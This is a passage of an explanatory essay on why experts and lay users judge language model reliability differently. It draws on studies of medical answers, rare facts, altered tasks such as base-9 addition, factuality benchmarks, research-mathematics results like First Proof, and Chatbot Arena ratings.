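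Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write deliberately inaccurate replies about common complaints such as heartburn, which most adults know something about. They judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review. In the earlier study, the errors were GPT-3's own, and "less accurate" included answers that most of the physicians were only doubtful about. Some of its questions also covered subjects few adults know anything about, such as whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. This difference in familiarity fits the claim that people miss errors on unfamiliar subjects, although neither study tested the claim by varying familiarity alone.

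Even in the encouraging study, nearly a quarter of judgments on inaccurate replies were favourable, and another fifth were neutral. Participants knew they were judging accuracy, while a worried parent at night might read less critically.

Physicians' judgments may also depend on more than accuracy. In an additional test by Shekar and colleagues, six physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Three other physicians, who knew the source, rated the AI answers lower. Because the groups were small and made up of different people, knowing the source may not fully explain the difference.

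People who ask a model a medical question can also run into problems before they have an answer to judge. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Three language models, tested alone, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. The researchers attributed the problem to how people and models interacted. The models looked less capable when lay people used them, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument.

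### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton thought that experts who catch errors in their own field don't become more wary in general. In a talk, he gave the example of a physicist who finds a newspaper article about physics full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes the foreign news (Crichton, 2002). He called this the Murray Gell-Mann Amnesia effect, after the physicist he had discussed it with.

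People could easily trust a chatbot on unfamiliar subjects even after catching its mistakes on a subject they know. A botanist who catches a chatbot's error about mosses may ask it about a pension an hour later and accept the answer. This idea is based on an anecdote rather than an established psychological finding.

No study seems to have directly tested how experts' experience of AI in their own field affects their trust in it elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues' survey comes fairly close, since it found that one answer often leaves people's beliefs about an unrelated question unchanged. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* suggests the opposite. It reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, so an error about mosses should reduce their trust in its advice about pensions. Neither study followed experts from their own field to another.

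Such a test would also have to establish whether the expert was wrong to keep trusting the system. Suppose a botanist asks rare questions about mosses and familiar ones about pensions. If the system is much better on familiar questions, its answers about pensions will be better, and the botanist would be right to keep trusting it on them. That trust would be a mistake if the botanist asked about an obscure clause in an old pension scheme, where the system is as weak as it is on mosses but the botanist doesn't know enough to notice.

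### Learning where a model fails

More experience helps people only if they notice the pattern in a model's errors. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI system, and showed them the result each time. Each problem was blue or green. Humans got 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI.

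When the AI system had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants chose that policy at the end, and 34% gave everything to the AI system. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", the shares were 73% and 15%. The mistake made only a small difference to the results. On the 20 final problems, the best policy would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI system. But the pattern was unusually easy to learn, because the problems came in two labelled kinds and participants were told after every answer whether it was right.

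Another approach is to tell people where a model fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this helped people predict a model's errors. An earlier attempt had not made people more accurate at answering questions with a language model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out, much as Steyvers and colleagues did, that someone may correctly distrust an answer and still be unable to solve the problem.

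Lists of weaknesses may also become less useful as models improve. Stringham and colleagues examined 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by skill, and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. The other 89% of GPT-4o's errors were on skills at which it usually succeeded, so a list of its weak skills would not have warned a user about them.

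## Rare facts and altered tasks

Besides sorting a model's errors by skill, we can predict where it will fail from how familiar a question is. Premise 2 implies that accuracy should fall as the subject or form of a question becomes rarer in the training text. Researchers have tested this by asking about facts that few documents mention and by changing one rule in common tasks.

### Why repetition should help

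A language model gets most of its knowledge from being trained to predict the next word of a text. For each word, the training program calculates a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty.

Suppose a model gives "Florence" a 1% chance after the words "Dante was born in". Raising that to 90% reduces the training penalty by ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, each time the sentence occurs. The total reduction is about 45,000 for a sentence that occurs 10,000 times, but only about 45 for a sentence about a minor poet's birthplace that occurs ten times. The model has to store both facts in the same limited set of parameters, so training favours the common one. The rare fact also causes only a few adjustments, which later text on other subjects can undo.

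### Early tests of rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy with the number of relevant documents in their training text. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of trivia questions right when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

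The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Ten "relevant" documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

Questions about rare facts might also simply be harder. To check, the researchers looked at people who had answered similar questions with the necessary text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is better evidence than the correlation because the questions stayed the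 same and only the training text changed.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts such as a film's director or a person's occupation. It measured the popularity of each question's subject by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models did better overall, mostly because they answered more of the questions about popular subjects correctly.

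Some of the right answers needed no knowledge of the subject. For example, a person's name often suggests their country, and accuracy on questions about countries was high whether or not the subject was popular. Someone who tried a few such questions might conclude that the model had learned facts about very obscure people.

Both research teams were pessimistic about progress. Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend in BLOOM's results that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on facts that rarely appear in its training text. That estimate considered only increases in size, and developers have since improved their models in other ways too.

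### Adding in base 9

People can't recall a fact they have never seen, but if they understand a procedure, they can use it in an unfamiliar setting. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could do this too. They changed one assumption in each of 11 tasks but kept the procedure the same. In one task, models had to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10.

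In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The number written 27 means two nines and seven ones. To add 27 and 45:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three ones. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 4 + 1 is seven. Write 7.

In base nine, 27 plus 45 is 73. The two numbers are 25 and 41 in base ten, and their sum is 66, which is seven nines and three ones. Someone who forgot about the base would write 72.

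The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it was prompted to work step by step, first without worked examples and then with 16.

| Base | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did worst in bases 9 and 11. These are the closest to base 10, but people seldom use them, whereas programmers use bases 8 and 16. GPT-4 mostly understood the instruction, since 90% of the time it could name the next number in base 9. Even 38.6% may overstate its ability, because about a quarter of two-digit sums in base 9 involve no carrying, and base-10 addition gets those right too.

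The examples closed most of the gap, which suggests that GPT-4 could follow the rule but often failed to do so without them. A user who knew about the weakness could have worked around it, but anyone else would first have had to notice that the sums were wrong.

Other tasks produced similar drops. GPT-4 could tell whether a chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but only 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, where guessing would have scored 50%. On most tasks, though, the models still beat chance after the change, and those that did better on the usual version generally did better on the altered one, so Wu and colleagues did not conclude that the models only recited.

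In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) chose tasks where they expected training on next-word prediction to cause trouble. One was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to decode. The researchers encoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" both ways. GPT-4 decoded the first version perfectly but decoded the second as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A reader who couldn't decode the message would see nothing wrong with that answer.

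GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely English sentence, decoding 51% of such messages correctly, compared with 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words. A model can therefore struggle with a common type of question about a common subject because the wording of the answer is improbable.

### Models that work through a problem first

Working step by step helps with such tasks because it can break an unfamiliar task into familiar parts, such as moving a single letter back through the alphabet. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 decoded nothing correctly for most shift sizes when it answered at once, but averaged 32% accuracy when it wrote out the steps. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to work this way before every reply.

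In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task. For example, it scored 100% when making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

A difference can't show up when both scores are close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order. In the cipher task, it did better with a shift of 13 than with 12 when the messages were less probable as English text. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable.

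For ciphers and acronyms, o1 also produced far more hidden reasoning on the rare version of a task than on the common one, even where its accuracy was the same. In those cases, a user would have waited longer for an answer to the rare version but would not have seen more errors.

That model is now two years old. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of how efficiently AI agents learn "unfamiliar interactive environments". That score rules out the idea that models can only perform tasks they have seen before. Familiarity may still matter, though. Showing that it doesn't would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task, both hard enough for the model to make mistakes.

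### Rare facts in 2025 and 2026

Language models have also become much better at answering questions about obscure facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which the leading models of the time scored below 50%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions and corrected errors in the answers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that accuracy on this version rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

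*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests specialist knowledge with 6,000 questions that an automated system wrote from authoritative sources in 42 fields, including law, health and engineering. The questions are meant to be so difficult that only an expert in the field would know the answers. One question is how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off, to one decimal place. Models answer without web search and are told that declining is better than getting an answer wrong.

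The scoring reflects that instruction. The net score is 100 × (c − i), where c is the share of answers that are right and i the share that are wrong, so declining doesn't lower the score. The researchers also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly right or declined.

In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the best accuracy, 39%. By early September 2026, the best was 67%, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops the questions that had become too easy, the best accuracy was 68% at the start of November 2026. The table breaks down the results for four models.

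| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Nov 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Some of these shares are calculated from the published measures. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so c − i = 0.54 and i = 0.11 × (1 − c). Solving these gives a c of about 0.59 and an i of about 0.05. Its row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

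Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the higher net score because it guessed less. This difference matters for premise 3, since anyone can see when a chatbot has declined to answer. A non-expert who asked 20 of these questions would get about four wrong answers from Fable 5.1, on average, and probably wouldn't notice most of them. The same person would get one wrong answer and about seven incomplete or missing ones from Gemini 4 Carbon, and would soon learn that the model had limits.

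Newer models do not always guess less. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, whereas Google's later Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. But Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 mainly because of its broader knowledge, and its hallucination rate was 55%, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also found that Claude Opus 5 guessed more often than its predecessor when uncertain, although its net score was higher.

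How often a model declines to answer also depends on whether the user insists on an answer. *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's description of how it runs the test, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to treat the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

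These results fit premise 2 less well than they seem to. Both tests use questions selected because models found them difficult, so the low scores partly reflect that selection. The results also show that models can fail to recall facts about subjects that interest many people. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a memory test on subjects that many users had shown interest in, with every answer in Wikipedia, yet there were still enough questions that models got wrong. Some details about a popular subject can appear in only a few places.

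General ability was also a poor guide to reliability on specialist facts. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong scores on broad tests, such as MiniMax M2, did badly on their test of such facts because they guessed so much. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with weaker general scores, did well. A user who correctly judged one model more capable than another could therefore still be wrong about which to trust for obscure facts.

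### How far search closes the gap

These scores measure only memory, so they don't apply to a chatbot that can search the web. A search engine needs just one page that states the fact, which means search should help most where a model's memory is worst. It did in the first experiments, where a model with 2.7 billion parameters, given a single retrieved Wikipedia passage, beat the much larger GPT-3 on the least popular PopQA questions.

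*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that retrieval also sometimes made large models do worse on popular subjects, because the retrieved passage was misleading. The researchers got better results by searching only when the subject was unpopular. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval greatly reduced the effect of rarity but did not remove it, since the search system was somewhat better at finding common facts.

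Memory still matters for a model that can search. Jackson and colleagues note that the model has to understand a question's acronyms and context to search efficiently. It must also recognise that it needs to search, and it may not if it is confident in a wrong answer.

For recent models, the evidence is less direct. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test in the FACTS set and 35% fewer on the memory test. The two tests use different questions, so the figures don't show how many memory errors a search would have corrected.

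In the invented example from the start of the argument, suppose that all the unfamiliar questions are rare rather than novel, that search finds a useful page for 80% of them, and that the system answers correctly from such a page 95% of the time. Its accuracy on unfamiliar questions would rise from 50% to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 86%. The gap between the accuracy the lay user sees and the accuracy the specialist sees would shrink from 25.9 points to about six. The specialist's remaining complaints would mostly be about things that search could not find.

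### What experts have not written down

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that much knowledge at the frontier of science has not been written down. They say new knowledge develops mainly through talk within small groups of experts and reaches print as the experts come to agree. Models learn from text, so they should be reliable on settled science but unreliable on science still in the making.

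One of their examples is the TEA laser, a type of high-voltage gas laser. Many of the scientists who first tried to build one from circuit diagrams failed. The diagrams showed a wire from a capacitor to the top electrode, but builders did not realise its length mattered. The capacitor was about the size of a car battery, so people naturally stood it on the bench, which made the wire too long. Groups with working lasers hung the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. Newcomers who learned from these groups copied the arrangement, and could succeed without knowing that a short wire has low inductance, so it opposes sudden changes in current less. This explanation appeared in print later.

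The other main example concerns judgment. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, sent some of them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called it professionally done, but the physicists decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had achieved little in science, and the paper and journal kept citing the same few people. The paper also read like a typical crank attack on relativity.

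Much of what the physicists used is written down. Databases list an author's publications, a journal's standing and who cites whom, and a model with search could look all of this up. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from text, but they object that a statistical measure of relevance would reject every radical idea, including the rare good one. To test whether models do this, researchers could give physicists and a model the same unconventional new papers, record which ones each would pursue, and wait to see which proved right.

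The laser is a better example of unwritten knowledge, but the physics of inductance was in textbooks. Someone who knew that the current had to rise very quickly could have worked out that a long wire would be a problem. A model can give advice that nobody has written down if it can derive that advice from what people have written. Better candidates for knowledge that a model can't derive include failed experiments that nobody published, the quirks of one instrument, and the feel of a tissue under a surgeon's hands.

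One wrong answer would not show that a model lacks such knowledge, since models make mistakes about published facts too. A fair test would start with a technique that works in some laboratories but not yet in others. Some newcomers would follow the published papers, some a model's instructions, and some would first visit a laboratory where the technique works. If only the visitors succeeded, the visit must have provided something the model lacked. The researchers could then give the model recordings of the laboratory's conversations. If its new instructions worked, the missing knowledge could be put into words. If they failed, it probably required practice.

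Collins and Thorne also claim, more broadly, that models that seem to reason better over time are really drawing on a larger body of human writing, or on corrections that developers put in by hand. Their evidence is an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing between three doors. ChatGPT failed the altered version in 2023, and models solved it a year or so later, after people had written about it. A panel of models and a panel of people gave "starkly different" answers to a new version that Collins and Thorne invented, but they expect models to solve that one eventually too.

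Better reasoning would produce the same improvement, so the prediction can't distinguish between the two explanations. One way to distinguish them is to keep a new puzzle secret, without publishing it or entering it into a chatbot. If later models solved it, new writing about the puzzle could not be the reason. Open problems in mathematics already provide a test of this kind, and models have solved several, so the claim is wrong as a general account of progress. But success in mathematics is weak evidence about laboratory skills, because mathematicians can write and check a complete proof on paper, and nobody can do that with the wiring of a laser.

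## Research mathematics: experts who asked novel questions

According to the argument, a domain expert who asks a novel question is most likely to expose a system's limits. Mathematicians and AI companies have asked language models thousands of such questions. The models failed on most, but answered some that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Thirty experts contributed to the project, and participants said that no mathematician could solve all 50 Tier 4 problems, according to Research in Poland (2025). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Problem writers also had a reason to look for AI's weak spots, because the prize criteria at one problem-writing retreat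 included how long the judges expected a problem to resist AI, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI has published only two of the problems, so it can let models search the web, where they may find useful papers but not the answers. The questions are not strictly novel, because each author wrote down a solution, but they are effectively novel to a model that hasn't seen it. OpenAI funded the benchmark and received 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, but this doesn't seem to have helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI did not receive.

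In July 2025 the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3% on Tier 4 and most leading models scored zero, as Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI results cited by Vellum. It answered 40 of the 41 unpublished problems left in the set correctly.

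Part of the rise came from better marking. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven because of errors, so earlier models may have lost points for right answers. The errors can't account for most of the rise. Even if o4-mini had solved all 19 faulty problems and received no credit for them, its true score would have been only 46%.

### Two results that no text contained

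In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives slightly more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement.

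An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. For infinitely many values of n, its proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014 (OpenAI, 2026). The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2 when n is a million, but it grows without limit. Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, and the model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries.

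Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that number theorists already knew the tools, though their use on this problem was apparently new. The model therefore produced a new answer by combining ideas that people had already written down.

The second result is easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Such a rule is reversible close up if two different inputs that are near each other never give the same output. This is true exactly when the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the rule's derivatives, is the same nonzero number everywhere. The conjecture said that every rule that is reversible close up is also reversible as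 a whole, meaning that no two different inputs give the same output.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable 5. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant has to be constant, and a short calculation shows that it is −2 everywhere. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Because two inputs give the same output, the rule is not reversible. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

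Anyone who can multiply fractions can do the second check, but finding the rule was much harder. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, calculates that roughly 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to equal zero, while a typical polynomial of this size has only 120 to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Experts had asked a novel question, and the answer showed how much the system could do.

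### What the announcements leave out

A few spectacular answers can't show how often models succeed. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) considers a deliberately vague claim, that some AI tools, at some expense and with some supervision, will manage some research tasks in some fields. The two results establish a claim of that kind, but not which tools can manage which tasks in which fields, or how much expense and supervision they need. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recalls Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". For example, OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems before announcing the unit distance result, but its announcement doesn't give the size of the collection. Someone who follows only the announcements sees a mix of questions that leaves out the failures.

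Published papers have the same bias, because people seldom write papers about attempts that made no progress. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and only 103 of them (14%) remained open.

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this by choosing the problems first. Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems and picked 68 conjectures from it for their interest and difficulty. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the five was probably Erdős's oldest open problem, from 1931, about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum,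 such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The other 63 conjectures (93%) remained open.

Less selective sets produce higher rates. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to a series of GPT models, with up to three attempts each. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. New instances of the same models reviewed these and accepted 84%, or about 105, but no experts checked the results.

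Of the counterexamples that came from the first two attempts and passed the review, roughly 60% were ones that a specialist would have tried early on. Others relied on loose wording in the conjectures. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. A question can therefore be called "open" even if nobody has examined it closely.

Somebody may already have answered a question that is listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an earlier screening of 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. The screening led to answers for 13, but eight of these were already in the literature, so those eight questions had looked novel but were only rare.

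*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had put to a model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of all the problems tried. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the 372 results. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

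### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that they have answered but not yet published. Unlike an open problem, each question is known to have an answer that an expert can find. The first batch of ten, in February 2026, was an informal trial. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the organisers posted the answers in encrypted form and let anyone try the questions for a week. OpenAI tried all ten and concluded that at least five of its proofs were probably right. It had also believed a sixth until outside mathematicians examined it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) adds that staff sometimes suggested strategies or chose the best of several attempts.

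For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran four systems themselves without human help, and 30 experts refereed the anonymised solutions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, published a decision on each. Of 39 solutions, 17 were correct or needed only minor repairs, three needed major work and 19 were rejections. The four systems together solved seven of the ten problems, and the best of them solved six. (A preliminary test had excluded questions that models could already answer easily, which lowers such scores.)

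The systems still tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's own earlier proof, in places line by line. 王 (2026) reported in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said the unsolved problems were further from the published literature but not necessarily harder. This supports a weaker form of premise 2, even in research mathematics.

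The pattern had exceptions. One problem relied on a definition that its contributor believed to be completely new, and all four systems solved it. The time people had spent on a problem was also a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Two systems gave essentially flawless solutions to a problem that had taken its contributors four to five months, but no system solved one that had taken about two weeks of part-time work.

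On that two-week problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of the contributor's earlier papers, which contains no such theorem. In another proof, it misquoted a result in a way that concealed the main difficulty, and the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake. A lay reader would have had little chance of telling which of the 39 solutions were correct, so premise 3 holds here even though the experts' questions often revealed ability.

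Scores rose in the third batch, in October. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and that ProofCouncil, a system in which several models check one another's work, solved nine. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

The table compares the sets for which the number of questions is known.

| Questions | System | Tried | Solved | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
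| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 41 | 40 | Author's answer |
| First Proof, third batch | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | Expert referees |
| Bloom's choice of Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | Computer |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI model | About 4,000 | About 234 | Computer, for some |
| Random recent conjectures | Three GPT models | 200 | About 105 | Same models |

The same model solved 98% of one set of research-level questions, 70% of another and 3% of a third, so the mix of questions matters as much among experts as it does between experts and everyone else. The third set was Bloom's 68 problems, which no mathematician had solved, so a failure on one of them doesn't show that the model knows less than the expert who asked. A chatbot's mistake about mosses does show this when a botanist catches it, because the botanist already knew the right answer.

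### Why mathematics may be special

A proof is unusually easy to check when it is written in a language precise enough for a computer to process. Adamczewski and Bloom stated each conjecture in one such language, Lean, and the model had to write every step of its proof in Lean too. A small program then tested whether each step followed from the rules, so a wrong proof could not get credit, though a model could still run out of time or money.

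Such a check helps developers in two ways. During training, they can reward the attempts that pass, which is the advantage LeCun saw in mathematics and programming. After training, they can run a model many times and keep only what passes. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. A reliable check would then find a correct proof for the user, who would otherwise have 100 confident answers and a 3% chance of picking a correct one at random.

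The check has limits even in mathematics. A computer can confirm a proof of the formal statement but not that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant, so Bloom reviewed each new translation into Lean by hand. Many arguments also depend on earlier results that nobody has yet put into Lean. First Proof used ordinary written proofs, which took 30 specialists to grade.

Developers can discard a model's failures more easily in mathematics than in most other subjects. OpenAI argued that a model that can keep a long mathematical argument coherent would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, but its announcement gave no results from those fields. Someone could settle the botanist's question by watching both mosses through a winter, but a developer could not repeat that thousands of times to train a model. A doctor can't try 100 treatments on a patient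 and keep the one that worked. In such fields, the accuracy of a single answer matters more than the best of many attempts, so success on open problems in mathematics is weak evidence about how far to trust a model's advice.

### How familiar questions hide ability

Everyday questions can also make a model look less capable than it is. If every recent model writes a good cover letter, a person who asks only for cover letters won't find out that one of the models can refute a conjecture from 1946.

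In the invented example, when the system's accuracy on unfamiliar questions improved from 50% to 90%, the accuracy that the specialist saw rose by 24 points, but the accuracy that the lay user saw rose by only two. The specialist would need to ask each version about 20 questions to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and the lay user would need to ask about 800. A lay user who notices only 30% of errors would need to ask each version about 2,700, and could reasonably conclude that progress had stopped.

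First Proof's third batch provides some evidence that easier questions may conceal the gap between models. One system in the batch was built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. All of its solutions contained major errors, and the referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That put it more than nine months behind the leading closed models, whereas Epoch AI had measured a lag of only about four months between open-weight and closed models on general benchmarks. However, ten problems and one open-weight system are a small sample, and Epoch AI made its measurement in May, before Kimi K3 came out.

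An ordinary question can even make a model look less capable than an expert's question would. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the Jacobian announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem remained open, presumably because the news was too recent for its training text. Someone who judged Claude by that reply would have thought it badly informed about a problem that a Claude model had just helped to solve.

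Very hard questions can also hide differences between models. Most leading models scored zero on Tier 4 in July 2025, and four of the five models that tried Bloom's problems scored zero in 2026, although the models that scored zero were probably not equally good. A question helps compare two models only if one is more likely to answer it correctly. As models improve, fewer everyday questions meet that condition, and non-experts have to rely more on tests that other people write and mark.

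## How test questions are chosen

A benchmark's makers choose its mix of questions. For example, Chatbot Arena uses whatever questions its visitors ask, while Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that leading models had failed to answer.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and now goes by the name Arena. A visitor to the website types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena converts the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. It assumes that each model i has a strength π_i, and that the chance of model i beating model j is

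π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The website has no answer key, so its ratings depend on what visitors ask and which errors they notice, the two halves of premise 3. The ratings also compare models only with each other, so they don't measure how often any model is right.

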